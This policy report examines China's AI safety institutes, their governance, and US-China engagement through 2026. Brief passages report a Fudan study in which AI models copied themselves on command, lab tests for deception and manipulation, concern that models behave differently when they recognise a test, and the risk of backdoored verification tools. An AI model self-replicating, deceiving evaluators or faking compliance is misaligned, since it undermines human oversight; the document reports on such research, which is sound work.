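Shanghai's acting mayor unveiled Shanghai AI Laboratory in July 2020. *Shanghai launches dedicated AI lab at WAIC* (He, 2020) reports that the same ceremony included investment deals worth more than 30 billion yuan, then about $4 billion. The setting suited the laboratory's main purpose of supporting China's AI industry and producing technical breakthroughs, and its work on safety came later.

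The laboratory also helps the city direct other people's research. In April 2025 it and the city jointly invited proposals for research on large models, in the Shanghai Municipal Science and Technology Commission's *关于发布 2025 年上海市“通用人工智能大模型”基础研究专项指南（第一批）的通知* (2025). Grants on the first topics were small, at 500,000 yuan (about $70,000) for one year. One topic was models that keep developing on their own through continual learning and feedback from their surroundings.

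Some Chinese scientists fear a stronger form of AI self-improvement. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) reports that Zheng Nanning, who had briefed the Politburo on AI that April, warned in Shanghai three months later that people could become unable to predict or control an AI in charge of its own training. The city's call covers a milder topic, and a laboratory can study self-improving models to make them safe. Still, Shanghai AI Laboratory promotes the technology whose risks it measures, whereas Britain's institute tests advanced models but does not compete to build them.

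The Party also sets Shanghai's direction more openly than it used to. According to Shanghai Observer's *After the Plenum* (2026), the Party's Shanghai committee adopted a policy document on the city's AI drive at its meeting on 24 July 2026. The laboratory's sponsor probably has to take that document into account.

### Who makes the decisions

Most Chinese research institutes follow one of two models, according to *借鉴企业管理核心理念，健全中国科研院所治理体系* (Xu, Ding and Liu, 2025). The director of a state institute works under the leadership of a Party committee, while the director of a non-state institute usually answers to a board.

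Where a Party committee is in charge of an institute, it makes the major decisions. Party rules require the leaders of state bodies to decide collectively on major policies, senior appointments, large projects and large sums of money. Presumably a joint laboratory with a foreign government counts as a large project and a joint paper does not. Researchers may therefore be able to write papers with foreigners quite freely, while their institute's leaders need permission for more formal cooperation.

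BAAI appears to follow the board model. In 2024 it had both a dean, Huang Tiejun, and a chairman, Zhang Hongjiang, who had run the software company Kingsoft. Having a board does not exempt an institute from Party oversight. The Party's constitution calls for a Party organisation in any research institute with at least three full Party members, and the science ministry told new-type institutions to set one up in its 2019 guidelines. Xu and colleagues recommend boards for a wider range of institutes but still want Party committees to set the overall direction.

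Who chooses the board members probably matters more than the Party organisation. If Beijing's science commission picks BAAI's board, the city can get what it wants without an order from a Party committee. Public sources do not establish who picks that board, or who formally appoints the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory. A foreign partner should ask both institutes who makes these appointments before signing anything that depends on their independence.

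Computer scientists with business careers have led Shanghai AI Laboratory. Its first director, Tang Xiao'ou, founded the surveillance company SenseTime and led the laboratory until he died in late 2023. His dual role is a closer tie between the laboratory and SenseTime than the language model they built together. Elmgren and Guest also found some people who worked for both, but did not try to measure the overlap. Tang's successor, Zhou Bowen, had directed AI research at the online retailer JD.com and worked for IBM, according to MERICS. The city of Shanghai very likely had some say in choosing both men, and evidently wanted people with scientific standing.

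Many researchers have a second employer. BAAI draws heavily on universities and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Singer and colleagues point out that Chinese university presidents are generally Party officials. A BAAI scientist who is also a Tsinghua professor therefore has a Party-led employer, however BAAI itself is structured.

Staff of state universities and institutes also usually need their employer's approval for work trips abroad, although the central authorities loosened the rules for academic exchanges in 2016. Officials can still restrict travel without issuing a new rule. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. A scientist who declines an invitation to a safety workshop in California may therefore be following advice he cannot mention, so his absence is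 weak evidence that he lacks interest in the subject.

### Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law

Critics of engagement often cite the broader powers in China's National Intelligence Law, which took effect in June 2017. Article 7 requires all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with law", and to keep secret what they know of that work. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask organisations and individuals for necessary help. Article 28 allows the authorities to detain people for up to 15 days for obstructing intelligence work, or to prosecute them if the obstruction amounts to a crime.

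American officials made Article 7 famous in their campaign against the telecoms company Huawei, reading it as obliging any Chinese organisation to hand over whatever the state wants. Murray Scot Tanner, an American specialist on Chinese security, gave an early version of this reading on the legal site Lawfare in 2017, stressing how often the law obliges people and institutions to assist. If he is right, BAAI would have to hand over a foreign partner's private test questions if an intelligence agency asked for them.

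In a 2018 declaration to American regulators, Huawei's lawyers at the Chinese firm Zhong Lun argued that the duty extends only to lawful intelligence work, and that Article 8 protects the rights and interests of organisations. Jeremy Daum, a scholar of Chinese law at Yale, has also argued that foreign commentators make too much of Article 7. The text supports him to a fair extent. It does not require an institute to volunteer everything it learns, and the phrase "in accordance with law" must place some limit on the duty.

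Donald Clarke, who taught Chinese law at George Washington University, replied to the Huawei declaration that the law's wording hardly matters, because the Chinese government does not need a statute to get what it wants from a company. This seems right, and it applies even more to an institute that depends on government funding. A phone call from the city's science commission would probably be enough to secure the institute's cooperation. Repealing Article 7 would therefore give a careful foreign partner no reason to share more.

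The law also does not help in choosing between Chinese partners, because it applies equally to a policy centre, a state laboratory and a private start-up. It is therefore not an argument against BAAI in particular. The secrecy requirement is more relevant. An institute that had passed on a partner's material could not lawfully admit it, so its assurance that it had never done so would be very weak evidence.

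Western governments can compel organisations to hand over information too, and American national security letters often come with a gag order. But the recipient can challenge the letter before an independent judge, while an institute in Beijing has no comparable way to resist.

### Who built CnAISDA

Singer and colleagues used dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language articles and Party documents to trace the origins of CnAISDA, the network of institutes that represents China abroad on AI safety. They found that a small group of well-connected experts, especially Andrew Yao, Xue Lan, Fu Ying and Zeng Yi, did much of the work to create it. These experts wanted a Chinese counterpart to the institutes that Britain and the United States had announced at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, which China attended.

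In June 2024 the American physicist Max Tegmark spoke on a panel at BAAI's conference, and several of the Chinese panellists responded enthusiastically to the idea of such an institute. A month later the Party leadership called for a system to supervise AI safety, without specifying which risks it meant. Several groups then seem to have competed for the role. Beijing and Shanghai set up their own institutions, and websites appeared that purported to belong to a Chinese AI safety institute. That September, Zeng showed a slide at the United Nations with a name very close to the one the network later adopted.

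A network let the government avoid choosing one institution over the others. It also let China join international discussions without putting new demands on its AI companies at a time when leaders wanted economic growth. Singer and colleagues think officials supported the network mainly because they wanted to take part in those discussions, and less because they worried about catastrophe. Their evidence is circumstantial but consistent. CnAISDA debuted in Paris, its website was only in English, and it had no role in testing models in China.

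The founders' worry about AI seems genuine, and some of it may have reached China's top leaders, even if they also want a say in international discussions. The official summary of a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025 warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response.

Singer and colleagues could not determine which part of the government backed CnAISDA, though they suspected the National Development and Reform Commission, the powerful economic planning agency. In July 2025 Huo Fupeng, an official from that commission, told CnAISDA's session at the World AI Conference that several institutions had founded the network with government support. According to Concordia AI, no official had publicly confirmed this before. Huo's appearance makes it more likely that his commission backed the network, but other ministries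 may also have been involved.

CnAISDA can decide very little. Its address and telephone number were at Tsinghua, and its members remain separate bodies with their own sponsors. The most concrete product of the July session was a new version of the voluntary safety commitments that 17 Chinese companies signed in 2024. Five more companies had joined, and signatories now also promised to take part in global dialogues on AI safety. But CAICT and its industry alliance run that scheme, and the summaries of how companies keep their promises are rather generic.

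### The 2024 review of counterparts

Before CnAISDA existed, foreign safety institutes had to work out for themselves which Chinese organisations to approach. In *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, Elmgren and Guest tried to help them by looking for organisations that did at least one of the main jobs of the British and American institutes: technical research (including testing), standards, and cooperation at home and abroad. They searched English-language reports on Chinese AI policy, then used Chinese search terms on Google, the Chinese search engine Sogou and government websites.

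A second reason for requiring close government links, besides influence on policy, was that foreign safety institutes are government bodies, so a Chinese government body would be a more natural counterpart.

Elmgren and Guest recommended five bodies. CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory and BAAI did all three jobs. They suggested CAICT for evaluations and thought it had considerable influence over Chinese companies because it led the industry alliance. CAICT's tests covered gender bias, violent content and "public order and morality", and one apparently checked whether a model made "appeals for rights", possibly out of concern about losing control of AI. Shanghai AI Laboratory was the stronger candidate technically. Its SALAD-Bench measures, among other things, whether a model will manipulate people or help with biological, chemical or cyber weapons. The other two recommendations were the standards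 committee TC260 and Xue Lan's institute at Tsinghua.

The review covered only institutions with government links, so it mostly left out university and company groups, however good their research. It is therefore not evidence that China's best safety research is state-backed. Elmgren and Guest also warned that recommending an institution did not mean blanket approval of working with it.

Some of Elmgren and Guest's advice has become outdated since October 2024. The United States put BAAI on the Entity List in March 2025. Shanghai AI Laboratory, which then had few examples of international engagement, has since produced a risk framework with thresholds for the most dangerous capabilities, and some of its scientists signed the 2025 statement of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. CAICT's head, Yu Xiaohui, warned publicly in July 2025 that advanced AI could be misused for chemical, biological,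 radiological and nuclear weapons. His warning expressed concern more clearly than anything Elmgren and Guest could cite from CAICT's tests.

Beijing Normal University describes Zeng Yi's Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance as a new-type institution supervised by the city's economy and information technology bureau. The institute's stated tasks include connecting safety research with industry self-regulation and government oversight. The bureau works mainly on the city's economy, so the institute may find it awkward to recommend that a local company hold back a model.

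### One word for safety and security

Chinese officials have tended to use *ānquán*, which means both safety and security, to mean security. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, whom Elmgren and Guest cite, found that when the Party called for "safe/secure, reliable and controllable" AI, it had historically meant mainly national security and China's sovereign control over the technology.

China's rules for chatbots treat political content as a safety matter. In 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China released standards that list 31 main risks; they took effect that November. According to China Media Project, violations of "core socialist values" top the list, including harm to national unity and social stability. Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it at least monthly. One set of sample questions, produced partly by a body that helped draft the standards,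 treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power and Taiwan's democratisation as a danger to national unity.

These tests affect what users see. China Media Project asked three leading Chinese models to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The models from Zhipu and DeepSeek named no programmes and instead described the government's efforts to protect minority cultures. Alibaba's Qwen named some but also praised official initiatives. Zhipu also sends people to international AI safety meetings.

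China Media Project interprets the 2024 company commitments as a Party-led initiative that puts political security first. It also notes that 10 of the 17 signatories had contributed to the chatbot standards. But big companies everywhere help write the rules they must follow, and a company that censors answers about Taiwan can still test honestly whether its model helps people make nerve gas. Some of the 31 risks in the standards would also appear on a Western list. The evidence shows that Chinese companies work with both meanings of *ānquán*, safety and security, and signing the commitments does not indicate which one a company takes more seriously.

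BAAI and Shanghai AI Laboratory are the vice-chairs of an expert committee on AI security and governance that the China Cyberspace Security Association set up in October 2023. The committee later published the first state-promoted collection of Chinese text for training models. Both institutes also test for dangers that concern Western institutes.

The difference can be hard to see in shared documents. Singer and colleagues reproduce the Chinese and English versions of the statement that CnAISDA presented in Paris. The English version uses "safety" in most places where the Chinese uses *ānquán*, but "security" in the proposal for international research networks. The English commits supporters to fighting "the manipulation of public opinion and disinformation", while the Chinese mentions only the making and spreading of false information, which in China can include true reports that officials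 deny. The English also calls for "early warning thresholds" for AI that could cause a catastrophe, while the Chinese calls only for early warnings. The English wording is a stronger commitment because a developer can be shown to have crossed a threshold.

"Safety" comes before "development" in CnAISDA's English name but after it in the Chinese name. Singer and colleagues think this may reflect an effort to stress safety abroad while keeping development first at home.

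The 2025 World AI Conference released an action plan that calls for shared platforms and mutual recognition of AI safety testing. A foreign institute that agreed to recognise Chinese "safety" results in general could end up endorsing a test of loyalty to the Party. It can avoid this by listing the specific tests it will recognise. For example, a test of whether a model gives working instructions for making a nerve agent means the same thing in both languages, so neither government has to define safety first.

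### Findings that companies and officials would not welcome

Chinese researchers sometimes publish unflattering results about the country's leading companies, even though an institute that depends on a city government has little to gain from embarrassing them. The best example from the institutes is Shanghai AI Laboratory's 2025 risk report. Its researchers tested 18 models, including ones from DeepSeek and Alibaba, for help with cyberattacks and weapons, manipulation of people, deception and self-replication. None crossed the laboratory's red lines, but most fell into the warning zone for manipulation, and the researchers could not rule out the same for biological and chemical risks.

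The laboratory named the models it tested, which was more open than CAICT's usual practice of withholding names. Publishing the results did not take much courage, though, because the laboratory had set the thresholds itself and American models also fell into the warning zone, so no Chinese company looked unusually careless.

In December 2024, Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University published *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*. They gave two openly available models the tools to operate a computer and told them to make working copies of themselves. Alibaba's model succeeded in nine out of ten trials and Meta's in five. Copying files on a machine the researchers had prepared is far from escaping human control, but the paper named a leading Chinese company and reported that its model did worse on safety than the American one. Fudan is a state university under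 Party leadership, so state control does not rule out this kind of candour.

Official documents have been more cautious. Technical guidance from TC260 in February 2024 encouraged companies to consider long-term risks such as deception and self-improvement. The first draft of the national standard based on that guidance, which would carry more authority, left these risks out. The reason may have been practical rather than political, since companies would have to test against the standard and nobody yet knows how to test for these risks.

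Criticising officials would test the institutes' candour much more than criticising Alibaba, and there is no well-known case of BAAI or Shanghai AI Laboratory publishing a study that faults Chinese police, censors or armed forces for how they use AI. Such a study is hard to imagine because in 2024 BAAI's own test platform counted it as a safety failure when a model produced content "harmful to the national image", and a frank report on police use of AI could easily be judged harmful in the same way.

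## How Western bodies have dealt with the institutes in practice

Foreign governments, companies and universities have had to decide how to deal with these institutes without knowing how independent they are. Many of their decisions came before the United States put BAAI on the Entity List in March 2025, so the listing cannot have caused them.

### From Bletchley Park to San Francisco

Britain invited China to the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, over the objections of politicians including the former prime minister Liz Truss. Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, led the Chinese delegation, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences was also invited. China signed the summit's declaration, which recognised that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. But Britain excluded China from some sessions on the second day, when a smaller group of governments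 agreed with leading companies on testing models before release. Sixteen months before BAAI's listing, Britain was therefore willing to hold a dialogue with China but not to exchange evaluations with it.

China took part in the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, but did not sign the ministers' statement. Zhipu, the Chinese developer that the US added to its Entity List in January 2025, signed the companies' safety commitments alongside OpenAI and Google.

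In November 2024 the United States hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. The members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. They reported on their first joint test, which examined a model from Meta. China was absent. One plausible reason is that it had no single body to send, since CnAISDA did not appear until three months later. Another is that the United States had built the network among allies and friendly countries, and would probably not have wanted a Chinese member even if there had been an obvious candidate.

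Entity List status explains little here, since several institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences were already listed but BAAI and Peng Cheng Laboratory were not. According to Concordia AI, a report for China's World Internet Conference a year later, in November 2025, observed that only a few countries took part in cross-border safety evaluations of the most advanced models. The report, led by Zeng Yi of the Academy and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, called for a wider system under the United Nations.

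### Talks between non-officials

The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere had also held two quiet meetings in Geneva in 2023 with Chinese experts, including people from Tsinghua University and state-backed institutions. They discussed the risks of AI and possible rules for it.

The scientists' counterpart to these meetings is the International Dialogues on AI Safety. BAAI co-hosted the March 2024 round in Beijing, where Yoshua Bengio and Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell signed a statement with BAAI's chairman and other Chinese scientists. The statement set out red lines, including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Later rounds took place in Venice in September 2024 and in Shanghai in July 2025. The dialogues move from city to city, so the choice of Shanghai after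 BAAI's listing is not evidence of a snub to BAAI.

The longest-running exchange with any of the institutes is between the Brookings Institution and CISS, the security policy centre at Tsinghua. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, count 14 rounds since October 2019. Each side has published its own research reports, and there are three reports on terminology. These are useful because *ānquán* can mean either "safety" or "security".

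The Pentagon put CISS on its Section 1286 list in June 2025, but this does not seem to have slowed its dialogue with Brookings. The two centres had held ten rounds by July 2024 and held four more over the next two years or so, keeping a pace of about one every six months. At that pace, roughly two rounds would have followed the listing, although the available count does not include dates. Brookings had little legal reason to stop, because a discussion of AI and security needs no Pentagon grant. The continued dialogue is therefore good evidence that the listing did not deter Brookings, but it does not show how a university laboratory with defence grants would behave.

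The results of the talks are harder to judge. Xiao Qian of CISS writes that experts on both sides share similar concerns despite their political differences, and singles out AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological misuse. R. David Edelman, who has spent seven years in an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security, discussed the same two dangers in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). But Xiao took these examples from an international scientific report that Bengio led, so the two sides may agree because they read the same literature. Xiao and Edelman also both have an interest in presenting the talks as worthwhile.

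Some exchanges, which diplomats call Track 1.5 dialogues, mix officials and non-officials. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) reports that the third round of one such dialogue took place in Beijing on 25 August 2026. Chinese government agencies, local authorities and think tanks took part, as did the Asia Society from the American side. The subjects included AI, trade and political trust. The summary does not name the Chinese think tanks, so it is unclear whether any safety institute was among them.

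### BAAI and Shanghai AI Laboratory before and after March 2025

The US Commerce Department added BAAI to its Entity List in March 2025 but did not add Shanghai AI Laboratory at the same time. Both are state-backed, build large models and do safety research, so comparing them is the most obvious way to look for an effect of the listing. If foreign partners withdrew from BAAI but not from the Shanghai laboratory, the listing would be a likely cause.

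| | BAAI before | BAAI after | Shanghai AI Laboratory before | Shanghai AI Laboratory after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign co-authors | Some, including from Columbia and Mila in 2022; no annual count | No count | No annual count | No count |
| Foreign speakers at its events | Sam Altman and Geoffrey Hinton, 2023 | Yoshua Bengio and Richard Sutton, June 2025 | No count | No count |
| Joint tests with foreign governments | Singapore, date unclear | Singapore, date unclear | None known | None known |
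| Public withdrawals by foreign partners | None known | None known | None known | None known |

Most of the data needed for the comparison has not been published. "No count" means nobody has published the figure, so it may be large or small. "None known" is slightly more informative, because the press would probably have reported a well-known university publicly breaking with BAAI, though not a professor who stopped answering emails.

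The available evidence is weak, and the best of it concerns conference speakers. Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Hinton, who had just left Google to warn about AI, gave talks at BAAI's 2023 conference. Bengio and Sutton, both Turing Award winners, spoke at the June 2025 conference, ten weeks after the listing. So the listing did not deter all eminent Western scientists from dealing with BAAI. However, Bengio and Sutton work in Canada, and neither depends on a Pentagon grant. A young American professor would have more to lose, and there is no record of how many people declined to speak.

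American companies did not cut all ties with BAAI either. Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models, continued to host BAAI's open models in 2025, which is consistent with the exemption for published software. Hosting files that anyone can download involves much less contact than a research partnership.

Shanghai AI Laboratory seems to have become more active abroad over the same period. Some of its scientists signed the 2025 statement of the International Dialogues, and Hinton held a public conversation with the lab's director, Zhou Bowen, at the World AI Conference that July.

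There are simpler explanations for this than foreigners who wanted a Chinese partner turning from a listed institute to an unlisted one. Zhou had recently taken over the laboratory, its safety work was growing, and it had an audience every July at the country's largest AI conference, which Shanghai hosts. Some of its safety work also remained domestic. One example, described by Concordia AI, is PACEbench, a late-2025 test of whether models can carry out cyberattacks under realistic conditions, which the laboratory wrote with Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

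A proper comparison would measure the share of each institute's papers with foreign co-authors, quarter by quarter, from about 2023 to the end of 2026. It would have to allow for publication delay, since a paper that appears in summer 2025 usually reports work that began before the listing. It would also have to count American co-authors separately, because a fall among Americans but not Europeans would point to American policy, though not necessarily to the Entity List.

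Even then, the Shanghai laboratory would be an imperfect control, because BAAI's listing may well have made university lawyers warier of every state-backed Chinese institute. If so, the listing would reduce work with both institutes, and an analyst who saw only a small gap between them would wrongly conclude that the listing had no effect.

### The official talks of 2026

The first official US-China talks on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024, came out of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in San Francisco six months earlier, according to Fudan University. The dialogue did not resume for well over a year after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, though the two governments said after a meeting in Busan in late 2025 that they would continue to cooperate on AI.

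When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to hold talks between their governments on AI but left the format open. The Chinese foreign ministry confirmed the agreement in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In early September, Chen's *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (2026) reported that the two sides were planning the first official talks of Trump's second term devoted exclusively to AI, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in the lead.

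On 8 September three American agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese companies, among them DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by collecting their outputs, and said the Chinese government was probably aware. Beijing called the accusation groundless. Bessent nevertheless met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September, and afterwards told reporters that the AI dialogue had been established. Bessent also said the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*).

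The talks may not have been only about AI. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes a round of economic and trade consultations and mentions AI in one sentence at the end.

Trump and Xi met in Washington a few days later. On 25 September the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, published Kelly, Mishra and Murphy's *Before the first AI crisis* (2026), which noted that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. That account was out of date within hours, because late that night the White House released a list of outcomes that included an AI dialogue, with its next meeting by November, and a channel for incidents. China announced both the next day. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two sides planned to sign a memorandum of understanding on military crisis communications.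 For AI they issued parallel statements, which are weaker than a formal agreement but still meaningful.

The White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and named the forum accordingly, but the Chinese statement called the forum the China-US AI Dialogue. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, also noted that neither side had explained what kind of incident would justify using the channel. By mid-November, it was still unclear what would justify using it or who would staff it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

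The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent described the American agenda before leaving for the next summit, in Shenzhen. He expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in charge of them. This would be a modest form of evaluation exchange between governments. The Chinese summary of what the leaders had agreed in September did not mention testing.

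Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). His wording varied between "any military decisions" and major military operations, and the latter would exclude smaller uses of autonomous weapons. In June, Sun Chenghao, a fellow at CISS, had suggested that the two countries extend their 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons to other strategic systems. The Shenzhen agreement is in line with his suggestion, but so would be any agreement about human control of weapons, and nothing public shows that either government got the idea from CISS.

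It is unclear whether the dialogue's November meeting took place. A caption to Gilad Abiri's 24 November article in the Chinese business outlet Caixin still described the dialogue as due that month. In the article, Abiri argued that the governments should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. The presidents held the discussion in Shenzhen, and a meeting of officials who know how to test models would be separate.

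### Who takes part on the Chinese side

A foreign ministry official led the Chinese delegation at the 2024 US-China AI talks in Geneva. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* lists the science ministry, the planning commission, the internet regulator and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology among the supporting agencies. The White House's National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the pairing of American technical experts with Chinese foreign policy officials a mismatch.

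In 2026 the US and Chinese governments assigned the talks to officials who handle trade. He Lifeng is responsible for economic policy, and Bessent came to New York with the US Trade Representative. The talks therefore carry more political weight than in 2024, when far more junior officials led both delegations. This choice also ties the talks to negotiations over tariffs and chips, where either side might use them as leverage.

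No public account of the official talks in 2024 or 2026 lists BAAI, Shanghai AI Laboratory, CAICT or CnAISDA as a participant. On 8 October, a Bloomberg reporter asked a foreign ministry spokesperson when the dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend. According to Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site, the spokesperson told the reporter to ask the responsible Chinese department but did not name it. The foreign ministry may therefore no longer be in charge of the dialogue.

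Some institutes may well contribute indirectly. CAICT belongs to the industry ministry, which supported the Geneva talks, as did the planning commission, CnAISDA's most likely patron. It would be normal for a ministry to ask its own think tank for a briefing. But this is an inference from the organisation chart, and writing a briefing paper is a much smaller role than taking part in the talks.

CISS is a visible commentator. Sun told Lim and Kok that an incident channel would need named contacts, a way to classify incidents and emergency procedures, but would not require the two countries to trust each other first. A CISS commentary went further and complained that Beijing had not publicly set out a clear agenda for the renewed dialogue, which left the United States to shape much of the discussion. The criticism is mild, but it comes from a centre whose founding chair, Fu Ying, is a former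 vice foreign minister.

The institutes would matter more if the governments exchanged testing methods. In China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment proposed technical exchanges on subjects including how to check whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. He Lifeng's trade officials cannot explain how to do this. The Chinese experts who could explain it work at places like Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT, and their American counterparts work at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the successor to the US AI Safety Institute. The Commerce Department, which listed BAAI, would then have to decide whether its own scientists could meet BAAI's.

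Kyle Chan of Brookings proposed at the same event that the two sides begin by sharing limited information about incidents, some of it already public, and share more over time. He also thought official talks mattered because Chinese participants need approval from the top. If he is right, the September agreement may do more for the institutes than any invitation from a Western university, because it shows their directors that Beijing approves of the subject.

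### Singapore, Britain and the European Union

Singapore belongs to the international network of safety institutes and has also tested models with BAAI. In April 2025, a month after BAAI's listing, Singapore hosted a conference on research priorities for AI safety. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Tsinghua and the Chinese Academy of Sciences attended. That October, Concordia AI held a workshop on advanced AI and cybersecurity in Singapore with Nanyang Technological University and a centre at the University of California, Berkeley. Berkeley had ended its partnership with Tsinghua but could still work with a Chinese safety organisation in a third country. This was presumably easier because Concordia AI is not one of the state-backed institutes.

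Britain has stayed closer to the position it took at Bletchley. It commissioned the international scientific report that Bengio leads, and China nominated Zeng Yi to the panel of government representatives that advised on the early editions. But Britain has announced no joint test with a Chinese institute. Chinese scientists can help review evidence for the report and download British test software without gaining access to the unpublished work of Britain's AI Security Institute.

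The European Union discussed AI with China at a high-level digital dialogue in Beijing in September 2023, and France signed a joint declaration on AI with China in May 2024. At the Paris summit in February 2025, China signed the main statement, which Britain and the United States refused to sign. The EU has no list like the Pentagon's, but it has not pursued joint testing, and its AI Office joined the network that China is not in.

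Of these governments, only Singapore is publicly known to have run a joint test with a listed institute. Britain and the EU could have done the same under their own laws but evidently did not think it worth the trouble or risk. American listings may have influenced them, since both work closely with Washington on AI. But Britain was already excluding China from testing in 2023, before the United States listed BAAI.

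### How much the listings explain

Georgia Tech is the clearest case of a university acting on the Entity List. In September 2024 it announced that it would end its part in an institute it ran in Shenzhen with Tianjin University, citing Tianjin's continued presence on the list. But Georgia Tech had stayed for nearly four years after Tianjin was listed in December 2020. The House Select Committee on China started asking questions about the partnership in May 2024, and this political pressure seems to have determined when Georgia Tech left.

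Michigan ended its partnership with Shanghai Jiao Tong University after criticism from the same congressional committee, well before the Pentagon listed that university in July 2026, so congressional criticism can end a partnership without a listing. The Pentagon's 2026 audits are stronger evidence that listings matter, because they targeted ties to listed institutions. But the universities were responding to a threat to their federal funding, which did not come from the listings alone.

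The effect of listing BAAI is even harder to isolate because several other things happened within a few months. In early 2025 the Chinese authorities were reportedly telling leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. The Commerce Department listed BAAI on 25 March. In April American tariffs on Chinese goods rose to 145 per cent. In late May the State Department announced that it would aggressively revoke the visas of Chinese students in critical fields or with links to the Communist Party. In June the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute and gave it a new emphasis on national security and on assessing foreign rivals' AI. Nobody has measured whether contact between Americans and BAAI fell during 2025, and if it did, there would be at least five possible causes.

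The US Justice Department ran its China Initiative, a programme of prosecutions that came to focus heavily on academics, from 2018 to 2022. Towards the end of the programme, Yu Xie of Princeton and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, and 72 per cent said they did not feel safe as academic researchers. Scientists of Chinese descent are the most likely to know colleagues at BAAI or Shanghai AI Laboratory and to read their papers in Chinese. Fear of investigation had probably made many of them cautious long before BAAI's listing gave them another reason to be.

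In December 2024, the United States and China renewed their 1979 science and technology agreement but limited it to basic research, excluding critical and emerging technologies such as AI. The Biden administration agreed to these limits three months before the Commerce Department added BAAI to its Entity List.

The official talks followed changes in trade policy and in the relationship between the two presidents, stopping after Trump's return and resuming during a trade truce. They continued despite several unfriendly acts. The accusations against six Chinese companies came 12 days before the New York talks, and new limits on China's access to advanced chips came three days before the Shenzhen summit. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes those limits as a source of fresh friction, but the leaders still met. BAAI and Peng Cheng remained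 on the Entity List throughout, and there is no sign that this held up the talks. Instead, the same wish for calm that made the talks possible appears to have stopped Commerce from adding new Chinese names to the list.

Listings directly block some exports and Pentagon-funded projects, and they have helped end some university partnerships, usually when Congress or the Pentagon also applied pressure. BAAI's listing plausibly also made American safety researchers less willing to work with it, because the legal burden of sharing anything unpublished rose sharply. But no published data shows that they worked with BAAI less after March 2025 than before, and Western governments had begun excluding China from their joint testing well before then.

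## What joint safety research and testing could give away

Western governments presumably left China out of their joint model tests because they thought the tests could give a rival something useful. How much a rival would gain depends on what is being studied or tested. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) tries to separate the safer subjects from the more dangerous ones.

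### Four risks and four areas of research

Bucknall and colleagues, who include Yoshua Bengio, picked four areas of technical work in which countries had begun to cooperate, or in which prominent people had urged them to. They judged, without running experiments, how far each area exposed a country to four risks, and left the benefits for others to measure. They paid little attention to who the partner was because, they argue, universities and governments already check a partner's identity but have little guidance on which technical subjects are dangerous.

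Joint work could make the most advanced AI more capable everywhere, which a country might regret if it wanted the improvement for itself. It could also help a rival catch up, or expose secrets about things other than AI. For example, researchers cannot estimate how much damage AI-driven attacks would do to a country's networks without knowing a good deal about those networks. A hostile partner could also use the project to do harm, perhaps by hiding a backdoor in shared software or misusing borrowed computers.

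Bucknall and colleagues were most comfortable with joint work on verification and protocols. Verification means checking a claim, such as a company's statement of how much computing power it used to train a model. Checking that figure doesn't teach anyone to build a better model. But an inspector who visits a data centre may learn about its hardware and security systems. A partner could also build a secret flaw into the checking tool and later use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying outsiders to find the flaws. Protocols are written procedures and definitions, such as a common definition of an AI incident, and they give little away because they mostly record what both sides already know.

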